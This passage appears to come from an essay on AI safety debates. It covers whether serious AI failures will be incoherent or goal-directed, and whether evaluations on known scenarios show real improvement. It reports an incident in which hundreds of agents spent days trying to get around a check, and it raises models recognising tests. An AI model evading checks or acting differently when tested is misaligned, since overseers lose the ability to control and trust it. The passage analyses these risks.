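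Another dispute is over what a serious AI failure would look like. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) questions a claim by Anthropic researchers that advanced systems will fail unpredictably rather than by coherently pursuing the wrong goal. If the researchers are right, today's messy incidents may closely resemble a later disaster. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit either description neatly. Hundreds of agents pursued a goal together for days, which is fairly coherent, but they were trying to get around a check that apparently didn't exist.

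Better results on repeats of known incidents can't settle these disagreements. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe would be better evidence if the company had not prepared for those eight in particular. The same objection applies to its new tests. If each new model did better than the last on scenarios that outsiders wrote and the developers had never seen, that would be evidence that the corrections carry over to new situations. The scenarios would also have to be convincing enough that the models took them for ordinary work.
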